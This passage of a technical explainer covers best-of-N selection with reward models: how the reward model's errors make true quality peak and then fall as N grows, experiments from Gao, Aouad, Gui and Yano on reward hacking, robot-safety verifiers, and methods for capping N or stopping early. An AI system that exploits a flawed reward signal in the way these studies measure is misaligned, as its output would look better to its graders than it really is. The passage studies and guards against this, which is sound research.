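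The overall distribution of scores is not enough to tell whether selection is safe. Heavy-tailed scores are harmless if the extreme ones belong to correct answers, and scores that look normal can include a group of incorrect answers whose scores are more spread out. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which top-scoring answers are correct.

### Why pairwise accuracy can miss the fault

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. If A is that share for random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, then

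accuracy at N = 2 − accuracy at N = 1 = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

A second candidate matters only when exactly one of the two is correct, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a single candidate is correct. Pairwise accuracy therefore determines the exact effect of adding a second candidate, but not the effect of adding a sixty-fourth.

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the pairwise accuracy A is 71%. A second reward model with the same averages of 1 and 0, but a standard deviation of about 1.27 for both groups, would also have a pairwise accuracy of 71%, and the two models would perform identically with two candidates. At N = 64, the second would return a correct answer 87% of the time and the first only 50%. As N grows further, the second model's accuracy would approach 100% and the first's would approach zero.

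A narrower fault is even harder to detect this way. If a reward model is wrong only in the top 0.1% of scores, only about 0.2% of random pairs include an affected answer. Sriraman and Block reasonably prefer pairwise accuracy to average numerical error, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. But for large N, the order among the highest scores matters most.

Quality can eventually fall as N grows even when the scores order most pairs of answers correctly. In one simulation by Gui, Shao and colleagues, where errors varied most for bad answers, the scores ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but quality peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.60 standard deviations by N = 512. On real candidate pools, however, low pairwise accuracy was about as good a predictor of where limiting N would help as a direct measurement of quality among the top-scoring answers. The reward models that failed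 among the highest scores in those pools were also poor at ordering answers in general.

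## What experiments show about gains and losses

In theory, true quality can keep rising as N grows, level off or fall, depending on the reward model's errors. To find out which happens in practice, experimenters need a measure of true quality for thousands of answers, and paying people to judge that many would be very expensive. They therefore use a larger reward model, an answer key or a simulator instead, and this choice affects which errors they can detect.

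### The first measured curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters generated several answers to each instruction in a wide-ranging set, a proxy selected the answer it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

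On average, the gold score rose and then fell as N increased. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score measured from the base model's average, the curve that fitted best was

gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how steeply the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence.

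Under this formula, the gain falls slowly at first as N rises past its best value. If the gain peaked at N = 16, for example, best-of-64 would still keep 90% of that peak, and the gain would not fall to zero until N reached about 4,200.

Gao and colleagues found the formula by trying different curves on results with N up to 1,000. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates, and the formula predicted the new results well. They suggest that α reflects ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes the true gain smaller than the gain in proxy score. They attribute β mainly to selected answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

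Larger proxies gave higher peaks at larger KL divergences. Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of parameters in the proxy.

The amount of training data mattered too, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking α and β to the amount of data.

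A 6-billion-parameter base model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. This suggests that a better base model doesn't make overoptimisation start earlier, though two model sizes are limited evidence.

Results for single prompts were much less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy chose "A sponge" at N = 10. At N = 100, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which the gold model scored below the base model's average. At N = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge".

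The sponge is the usual answer to the riddle, so the gold model is also only a proxy for human judgement. This kind of experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so it may understate how much quality falls.

### How much the comparisons can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a developer should optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons, and how large a gain to expect.

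Their theory assumes a large collection of possible answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of these answers is relevant to any given prompt. If the developer allows a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise expected quality by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K is the one Mroueh proved for proxy scores. The limit from M comes from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the developer can at best find the highest-quality answer among those 2pM. The limit then follows from the √(2 ln n) formula for the highest of n normal draws.

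If p is 1% and K is large, the gain is at most 2.9 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons, 3.6 with 30,000 and 4.2 with 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a way to get close to this limit. The developer picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair to rank them all. For large budgets, the gain approaches the same formula with p√(2M) in place of 1 + 2pM. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the two limits differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. Noisy labels reduce the gain but do not change how it grows with M.

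*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that the number of candidates, N, imposes a similar limit of √(2 ln N) standard deviations, even with a perfect selector.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like ln(pM). Slower growth wastes information in the comparisons, and faster growth risks overoptimisation. For best-of-N, K is close to ln N − 1, so this means increasing N in proportion to M. A developer with ten times as many comparisons could justify about ten times as many candidates, or only about three times as many if the achievable gain is closer to the lower limit.

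The advice does not give a value for N, because nobody can directly measure p, which is a simplified representation of how well comparisons made on some prompts apply to others.

The theory also doesn't predict that quality will fall. In the proof that the gain is achievable, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers expected quality. Expected quality can fall only if the reward model scores some answers higher than the comparisons justify.

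### Testing the rule with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used the same design as the 2022 work but with much larger models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot comparison site, they drew 600 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and formed 300 pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons.

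The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For every proxy, they found the N with the highest average gold score and recorded the gain over a single draw. They then checked which function of M best described how this peak gain grew.

| Function of M | Variation explained (0.6B proxies) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

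The gain clearly grows very slowly with M, but the evidence that it grows as √(ln M) rather than ln M is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) is almost linear in ln M, so the two functions fit nearly equally well. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for the 0.6B proxies, but tests on noiseless labels favoured √(ln M) for the two larger sizes.

If the fitted curve is right, increasing M from 600 to 6,000 produced 41% of the total improvement. Increasing it to 60,000 produced another 36%, and the last 240,000 comparisons produced only 23%.

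The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% differed from the gold model's true preference. For the 0.6B proxies, the noisy-label fit explained 95.1% of the variation. Replacing best-of-N with exponential tilting made almost no difference. The gold scores on four prompts they examined closely were skewed towards low values, so the pattern does not seem to require quality to be exactly normally distributed.

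The results also showed no sign of the 2,000-comparison threshold from 2022, even though the range began at 600 comparisons. The newer proxies probably needed fewer comparisons because they started from more capable language models.

Training sets with more comparisons also covered more prompts, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore overstate the gain from collecting many more comparisons on the same few prompts.

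The experiment also does not confirm the mechanism in the proof. In the proof, the developer learns only about answers that appear in the comparisons. The experiment's test prompts were all new, so the trained reward models must have generalised from features of the text. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find the best N for each proxy. A developer without such a score might choose a worse N and gain less.

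### How often public reward models fail

The quality of the reward model makes a large difference even at moderate N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the same language model, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Average performance after selection correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward models' scores on an ordinary test of ranking ability. Because N was fixed at 16, the experiment doesn't show whether any reward model would have done better with fewer candidates.

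Gui, Shao and colleagues examined that question using public data. They paired each of 13 reward models with each of five tasks, which gave 65 pairs. The tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. The data contained 32 answers to each prompt, and answer keys or automatic checks had already established which were correct.

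For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were worse than average in only six of the 65 pairs, and all six involved MBPP+. With a deliberately crude scorer, included as a check, the top four were worse than average on all five tasks, so the comparison could detect failures outside programming.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairwise accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost between best N and N = 32 |
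|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only clear case of accuracy rising and then falling. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2, and the 95% confidence interval for the later loss runs from 1.8 to 10.0 points. The Skywork model showed the same pattern, but its loss could be due to chance.

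With the other four models, selection lowered accuracy from N = 2 onwards because all four ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly. The loss for InternLM2-1.8B was not significant after correction for the number of tests. A developer could have discovered the problem with a simple ranking test. The Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters, so size did not prevent the problem.

The same reward model could help or harm accuracy depending on which language model wrote the answers. When Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, the four that Eurus-RM-7B ranked highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were 12.7 points less accurate than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between its peak and N = 32. The other five reward models also helped with some language models and harmed with others. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward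 model tested on one language model's answers will work on another's.

The incorrect programs with the highest scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often came with an explanation outside the code. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the required function. These are only correlations, but such programs resemble the confident wrong paragraph in the egg example.

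The survey stopped at 32 candidates, so it could easily miss faults confined to the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues also ran a larger test with 256 answers per problem from a Qwen model. Four reward models scored the answers to two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K. When the reward models received each question and answer in the normal format, none of the eight curves showed a statistically clear fall.

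One of these reward models, Tulu-3 8B, failed when the researchers changed only its input. They gave it the answer without the question, formatted as if a user had written it. Accuracy on MATH-500 then peaked at N = 4 and had fallen 6.0 points by N = 256. When they kept the usual format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", accuracy didn't clearly fall. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the unusual format probably contributed. A developer can cause overoptimisation by passing text to a good reward model in the wrong format.

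### Robot controllers

Best-of-N can also choose among a robot's possible movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested it on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In each of their 60 simulated cases, a robot arm had to complete a task, such as moving an apple to a plate, without breaking safety rules about grasping objects or touching obstacles and human hands.

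The controller proposed N short sequences of movements, with N from 1 to 75. A verifier, serving as the reward model, simulated each sequence for five control steps and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process began again.

Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. In one condition, they added noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows results over all 60 cases, with ten attempts at each.

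| Condition | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate verifier, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Flawed verifiers, N = 75 (average) | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, selection with a flawed verifier still achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in safety violations.

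Results were much worse for some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with a verifier that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. With more repetitions, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. In a banana-placing task, the robot finished every attempt, but the share of attempts with a violation rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, a harm that the task success rate alone would not have shown.

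Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each figure for a single task comes from only ten attempts. In the tasks near human hands, the verifier's score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so the decline there is not by itself a case of the proxy score rising while quality falls. Placing a frying pan is a clearer example of a misleading score. With noisy object positions, the predicted reward rose from 0.12 at N = 5 to 0.20 at N = 75, but the robot almost never completed the task. With an accurate verifier, it reached 100% safe completion.

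An unsafe movement can be selected in two ways. The verifier may predict the violation but give more weight to progress on the task, which can happen even when its predictions are accurate. Or it may fail to predict the violation. Among 40 of the cases, unsafe movements of this second kind rose from 17 at N = 5 to 50 at N = 75 when the verifier underestimated the arm's response, and from 16 to 42 when it overestimated the response. Discarding every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe would not remove these, because it predicts they are safe.

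Robot control also involves more chances for error than answering a question does. An attempt lasted up to 200 control steps, with up to 40 separate selections. If each selection had an independent 1% chance of choosing an unsafe movement, the chance of at least one unsafe choice in 40 selections would be 33%.

### Why some studies find losses and others find gains

Results on the same benchmark can differ with the reward model and base model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports that accuracy on GSM8K peaked and then fell as N grew, while Gui, Shao and colleagues found no clear fall. The outcome depends on how the reward model ranks the base model's best-scoring answers.

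Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some prompts falls. Yano and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and programming problems with up to 8,192 candidates. For one Skywork reward model, average accuracy rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. But accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems that they classified as showing reward hacking, which is unsurprising given how they defined that group. For three other reward models, average accuracy also rose while accuracy on some problems fell steeply.

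Accuracy sometimes levels off as N grows. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) describe a mathematics question that a small Qwen model answered correctly 30% of the time. Selection with a public reward model raised this considerably, but it stayed below 80% even at large N because the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped. On about 175 of 500 problems, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success. When accuracy levels off in this way, a study may report steady gains if it stops at a small N, or no benefit from more candidates if it starts at a larger one.

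The same set of answers can count as a gain or a loss depending on how quality is measured. Suppose best-of-N improves the answer by one point on 90% of prompts and makes it 20 points worse on the other 10%. Its win rate is 90%, but average quality falls by 1.1 points. Sriraman and Block note that their favourable results for best-of-N concern win rate, while earlier work found the method suboptimal for expected reward. The distinction matters less when answers are simply right or wrong, because expected reward is then a special case of win rate.

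Relying on a gold model creates a further problem on tasks where answers could be checked exactly. About a third of Aouad and colleagues' test prompts involved coding, and the gold model's scores determined which program counted as better. If a gold model gives high scores to the same polished but faulty programs as the proxies do, the gold score can rise with N while fewer of the selected programs work.

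## Choosing N and saving on candidates

Developers can find a good value of N by measuring how true quality changes with N on their own prompts. This requires labelled answers, but one labelled pool per prompt is enough to test every N up to the size of the pool. Developers can then use the chosen N as an upper limit and save computation by drawing fewer candidates for prompts that don't need as many.

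### Measuring quality at every N

The procedure is the same as for trait rates, except that the label is each answer's true quality. The developer draws K answers to each of several hundred representative prompts, scores them, labels them using an answer key, tests or human judges, and sorts them by score, lowest first. With qⱼ for the true quality of the answer in position j,

quality at N = Σⱼ [ C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N) ] · qⱼ

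As before, the fraction is answer j's chance of winning when we choose N of the K answers at random without replacement. The formula averages over every possible set of N answers, so it is more precise than running best-of-N once on the first N answers. It is also unbiased for any N up to K. The developer then averages the results over prompts.

Suppose a prompt has five answers, ranked from lowest to highest score, and only the third and fourth are correct. The table shows each answer's chance of being chosen.

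| N | 1st (wrong) | 2nd (wrong) | 3rd (correct) | 4th (correct) | 5th (wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best choice is N = 2. With two candidates, the correct answers often beat the two weak ones, and most draws still don't include the top-ranked wrong answer.

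Gui, Shao and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of one more candidate. Each difference in quality between neighbouring positions j and j + 1 counts in proportion to the chance that the best of the first N draws is at or below position j and the next draw is above it:

C(j, N) · (K − j) / [ C(K, N) · (K − N) ]

In the example, quality rises by 1 between the second and third positions and falls by 1 between the fourth and fifth. Going from one candidate to two gives the rise a weight of 0.3 and the fall a weight of 0.2, so accuracy increases by 0.1. Going from two to three gives the rise a weight of 0.1 and the fall a weight of 0.2, so accuracy decreases by 0.1. If quality rises and then falls along the sorted list, accuracy has a single peak as N grows, and the developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't raise accuracy.

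Quality changes slowly near its peak, so a smaller N is often nearly as good. Under the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold scores, if the gain peaks at N = 16, best-of-8 achieves 96% of that gain with half the computation.

### Choosing a cap on one half and checking it on the other

The winner's curse also applies to the choice of N, so the N with the highest measured quality usually looks better than it is. A developer can guard against this by choosing N on half of the prompts and measuring its benefit on the other half.

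Gui, Shao and colleagues tested this procedure on their 65 pairs of reward model and task. Their upper-tail measure was the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus that of all 32. If it was negative on one half of the prompts, they capped N at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 gave the highest accuracy on that half, and otherwise they left N at 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated.

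In nine of the 130 resulting tests, capping N at the best value from one half clearly improved accuracy on the other half. The upper-tail measure predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983, meaning that a randomly chosen case where a cap helped had a 98.3% chance of a worse reading than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Plain pairwise accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.042, so the data do not show that either predictor is better. A third predictor, which used the spread of the scores and no labels, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

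Compared with always using N = 32, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs. Nearly all of this gain came from the six MBPP+ pairs with a negative upper-tail measure, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points on average. In four of those six, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so the right response was to stop using that reward model for programming. Gui, Shao and colleagues got similar gains by softening the selection rule instead of capping N.

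These results suggest that a developer can save work by first checking whether the reward model correctly orders pairs of the base model's own answers, since failure on this check was a good warning sign in this data. Pairwise accuracy alone is not enough to choose N, which still requires the full quality curve.

### No conclusions beyond the pool size

A quality curve that is still rising at N = K is no evidence that a larger N is safe. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that for any such curve, another curve matches it arbitrarily closely up to K but eventually returns to the average quality of unselected answers.

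A test on 500 prompts at N = 64 would probably miss the effect of a heavy-tailed error that occurs once in 10,000 answers, as in the earlier example. A developer who wants to use a larger N therefore has to draw, score and label a larger pool.

### What reward-model benchmarks can tell a user

Public benchmarks can help a developer decide which reward models to test. *RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five areas, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Choosing among four answers is closer to best-of-N than choosing between two.

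The average score can hide large differences between areas. The highest-scoring model in the paper's results, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% on staying on topic and only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5% but did best of the leading models on mathematics, with 89.8% against the Skywork model's 77.6%. A developer should look at the score in the area closest to the intended use.

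Benchmark scores tend to predict gains from selection, as the correlation of 0.87 at N = 16 showed. *RM-Bench* (2024) found the same tendency on programming and mathematics problems, though with only one base model, Tulu 2 13B. The pattern can be different for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results when developers trained language models against them.

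A benchmark of this kind does not show which N to use. *RewardBench 2* has only four answers per prompt, so it provides little evidence about answers that score in the top 1%, and almost half of the winners at N = 64 come from that group. Its answers also come from 20 language models and some human writers, so a reward model that ranks them well may still misjudge answers from the developer's own base model.

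### Sharing a budget among prompts

Using the same N for every prompt wastes candidates on easy prompts and gives hard ones too few. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with an exact checker and two prompts, where a single draw succeeds 95% of the time on one and 5% on the other. With 25 draws each, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. If the developer instead makes 10 draws on each and then uses the remaining 30 on whichever is still unsolved, the expected number rises to 1.87. The hard prompt usually gets 40 draws instead of 25, which raises its chance of success from 72% to 87%.

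AdaBoN applies this idea to a batch of prompts and a learned reward model.

1. Draw the same number of answers to every prompt and score them. This first stage uses about three quarters of the budget.
2. Estimate each prompt's score distribution by placing a small bell curve on every observed score and adding the curves together.
3. Simulate further draws from these distributions to estimate how much the best score for each prompt would rise with one more answer, two more, and so on.
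4. Assign the remaining answers one at a time, each to the prompt where it adds most to the expected best score.
5. Generate all of the assigned answers together and return the highest scorer for each prompt.

Assigning answers one at a time gives the best allocation if the estimated distributions are right, because each extra draw on a prompt adds no more than the one before. The procedure compares increases in score within each prompt, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. It also needs only two rounds of generation, which keeps the delay short.

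Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on four language models and three reward models, using batches of five prompts with an average of 120 answers per prompt. They added up the best scores in each batch and compared the total with that from an even split of the same budget. AdaBoN's median win rate was between 54% and 62%, depending on the pair of models. It performed about as well as an even split with a budget 20% larger. Win rates rose with batch size, because larger batches gave AdaBoN more chances to move answers from one prompt to another.

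A product that answers one question at a time cannot use the method in this form. The method is also less suited to reward models that give only a few distinct scores, since step 2 assumes a smooth distribution of scores. The gain was smallest for a pair of models whose scores mostly had a long lower tail, probably because drawing more answers adds little to the best score on any prompt.

A more serious limitation is that Raman and colleagues measured success by the proxy score. AdaBoN sends extra candidates to prompts where it expects the score to rise most. If the scores on a prompt vary widely because the reward model makes large errors on it, the extra candidates go where overoptimisation is most likely. A developer can limit this risk by applying the audited cap to each prompt as well as to the average.

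### Stopping when another draw costs more than it gains

Another approach draws answers one at a time and stops when a further draw is no longer worth its cost. Economists call this the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best. Martin Weitzman solved it in the 1970s. If each draw costs c and its value v comes from a known distribution, the best rule is to stop once the highest value so far reaches the threshold τ that satisfies

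E[ max(v − τ, 0) ] = c

The left side is the average improvement from one more draw for someone who already has a value of τ. Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each draw costs 0.005. Someone with a value of 0.9 has a 10% chance of beating it on the next draw, by 0.05 on average, so the expected improvement is 0.005. This equals the cost of a draw, so the threshold is 0.9. Reaching it takes ten draws on average, but the search can end after the first.

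For a language model, the distribution of scores is unknown and differs between prompts. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate this distribution during the search.

1. Draw a minimum number of answers and score them.
2. Fit an exponential curve to the upper half of the scores, after replacing each score r by eʳ.
3. Use the fit to estimate the prompt's 99th-percentile score, which serves as the benchmark for a very good answer.
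4. Convert scores into acceptance rates. An answer at or above the benchmark has a rate of 1, and a lower one has twice the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer it to an answer at the benchmark. One point below the benchmark, the rate is 54%.
5. Calculate the stopping threshold from the acceptance rates and the cost of a draw, adding a margin for uncertainty in the fit. Stop if the best answer so far reaches the threshold, and otherwise draw another and repeat from step 2.

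In a simpler version, the developer sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. With a target of 0.9, the search ends once the best answer is within about 0.2 points of the estimated benchmark.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. For targets of 0.75 and above, it matched the average acceptance rate of ordinary best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers, with larger savings at stricter targets. With equal numbers of answers, its best score beat that of ordinary best-of-N more than 54% of the time at most cost settings. Both comparisons gave ordinary best-of-N a separate N for each prompt, matched to the adaptive method's results on that prompt. The savings therefore came from stopping early after an unusually good answer, and exclude any benefit from generating more answers for hard prompts than for easy ones.

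The threshold will be wrong if the upper tail does not follow the fitted curve. Drawing answers one after another also takes longer than generating them all in parallel, although a developer could draw them in small groups. Because the rule depends only on the score, a bad answer with a very high score will end the search just as a good one would.

### Stopping before incorrect answers take over

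Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule meant to prevent overoptimisation and save computation. It uses their estimate n\*, the number of candidates at which the best incorrect answer's score catches up with the best correct answer's. Calculating n\* requires the average and spread of scores for correct answers and for incorrect ones. These are unknown without labels, so the rule estimates them as follows.

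1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores.
3. Treat the curve with the higher average as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
4. If the lower curve has the wider spread, calculate n\* and stop once the number of answers reaches it. Otherwise continue to the planned N, refitting the curves as answers arrive.
5. Return the highest-scoring answer drawn so far.

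Step 3 fails when incorrect answers score higher on average, which happened in 11% of the cases Yano and colleagues examined. This is often harmless, because if the incorrect answers also have the wider spread, the condition in step 4 isn't met and the result is ordinary best-of-N. But if the correct answers have the lower average and the wider spread, the rule stops too soon, since accuracy would have recovered at large N. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the two averages to differ by at least one point reduced that to 0.4%, but it also reduced the share of cases covered in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

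Those percentages come from answers with known labels. In practice, the rule may have only a few dozen unlabelled scores. The two fitted curves might separate long answers from short ones, or two styles of solution, instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues acknowledge the method needs more study where scores do not form two clear groups.

The table shows their results on mathematics and programming problems with a planned N of 8,192. The last column covers only the problems they classified as showing reward hacking.

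| Reward model | Accuracy without stopping | Accuracy with stopping | Candidates saved | Accuracy on reward-hacking problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 28% | 3.7% → 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 21% | 17.9% → 20.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 28% | 4.9% → 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 32% | 5.7% → 11.6% |

The rule saved about a quarter of the candidates with almost no loss of accuracy overall, but it only partly prevented the drop in accuracy on the reward-hacking problems. With the Llama reward model, accuracy on these problems still fell considerably despite early stopping, to 19.0% at N = 32. The rule saved a smaller share of candidates at smaller budgets, between 5% and 9% with a planned N of 64 and between 13% and 21% with 256, with accuracy up to 0.2 points lower.

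Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five settings of Kalayci and colleagues' rule. At an average of 32 answers per problem, accuracy was nearly identical. At 1,024, it was 33.9% with their own rule and at most 32.2% with the other. But a rule that never stops before 32 answers cannot help with the six programming cases above, where accuracy peaked at N = 1 or 2, and detecting those failures in time would have required labels.

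### Dropping weak candidates before they are complete

Developers can also save computation by abandoning weak candidates early, because many answers that end up with low scores already score low after a few sentences. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, illustrate this with a request for help stealing from a bank account. An answer that began with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete, while one that began to describe how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

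Their method takes advantage of how little memory short texts need. A graphics processor (GPU) that can hold only about a hundred complete answers may be able to hold the beginnings of thousands.

1. Start as many answers as the GPU can handle, possibly several thousand.
2. Continue them all until memory is nearly full.
3. Score the unfinished answers with the reward model and discard a fixed share with the lowest scores.
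4. Continue the rest, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every remaining answer is complete.
5. Return the complete answer with the highest score.

In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to a prompt and scored each after 256 tokens. Discarding every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. This figure is an ideal, because nobody knows the winner's early score in advance. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they report that their method ran on one GPU and reached scores that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in a similar time.

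The method fails when a good answer starts badly. Developers normally train reward models on complete answers, so scores for partial answers are less reliable, and a solution that begins with a slow but necessary derivation may lose to one that confidently states a wrong result in its first line. The returned answer also has to score well at every check, so the formulas for score rank and KL divergence are no longer exact.

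Speculative rejection makes very large values of N computationally feasible, but it doesn't reduce their risks. Sun and colleagues designed it to imitate best-of-N with more than 1,000 candidates. At that scale, faults in the top 0.1% of scores begin to matter, and few developers have labelled pools that large.

A developer can test all four methods on the labelled pool before deploying any of them. Kalayci et al. and Yano et al. both evaluated their rules by replaying stored answers in random order, which requires no new generation. For speculative rejection, the developer can cut the stored answers off after, say, 256 tokens, score the fragments, and compare the true quality of the surviving answer with that of the answer ordinary best-of-N selects.

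## Choosing among several high scorers

A cap on N limits how extreme the top score is likely to be, but best-of-N still returns whichever candidate scores highest. A developer can instead draw a large pool and choose at random among several of its high scorers, so that a single misleading score no longer determines the answer. Researchers have proposed several rules for doing this, which differ in how much probability they give each candidate.

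### Weighting candidates by their scores

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the candidate's score. The rule approaches ordinary best-of-N as β goes to zero, and a uniformly random choice among the candidates as β grows.

In the egg example, where best-of-5 returned the wrong paragraph (score 1.9) instead of the good answer (1.6), soft best-of-N with β = 0.5 returns the wrong paragraph 62% of the time and the good answer 34%. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these percentages, but multiplying the scores does, so developers have to set β separately for each reward model.

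As N grows with β fixed, soft best-of-N approaches exponential tilting, the ideal result of KL-regularised training. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Once N is large enough, more candidates barely change the results, and β alone controls the strength of selection. But a small β needs a very large N. If scores span 10 points and β is 1, tilting can make an answer up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, while soft best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely.

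Exponential weights give little protection against extreme scores. With β = 1, a candidate that scores 20 points above another gets almost 500 million times its weight. So if a reward model occasionally makes huge errors, soft best-of-N behaves much like best-of-N. Computing the weights from score ranks instead of raw scores avoids this problem.

For any given pool, the effect of a small increase in 1/β on the average quality of the chosen answer is

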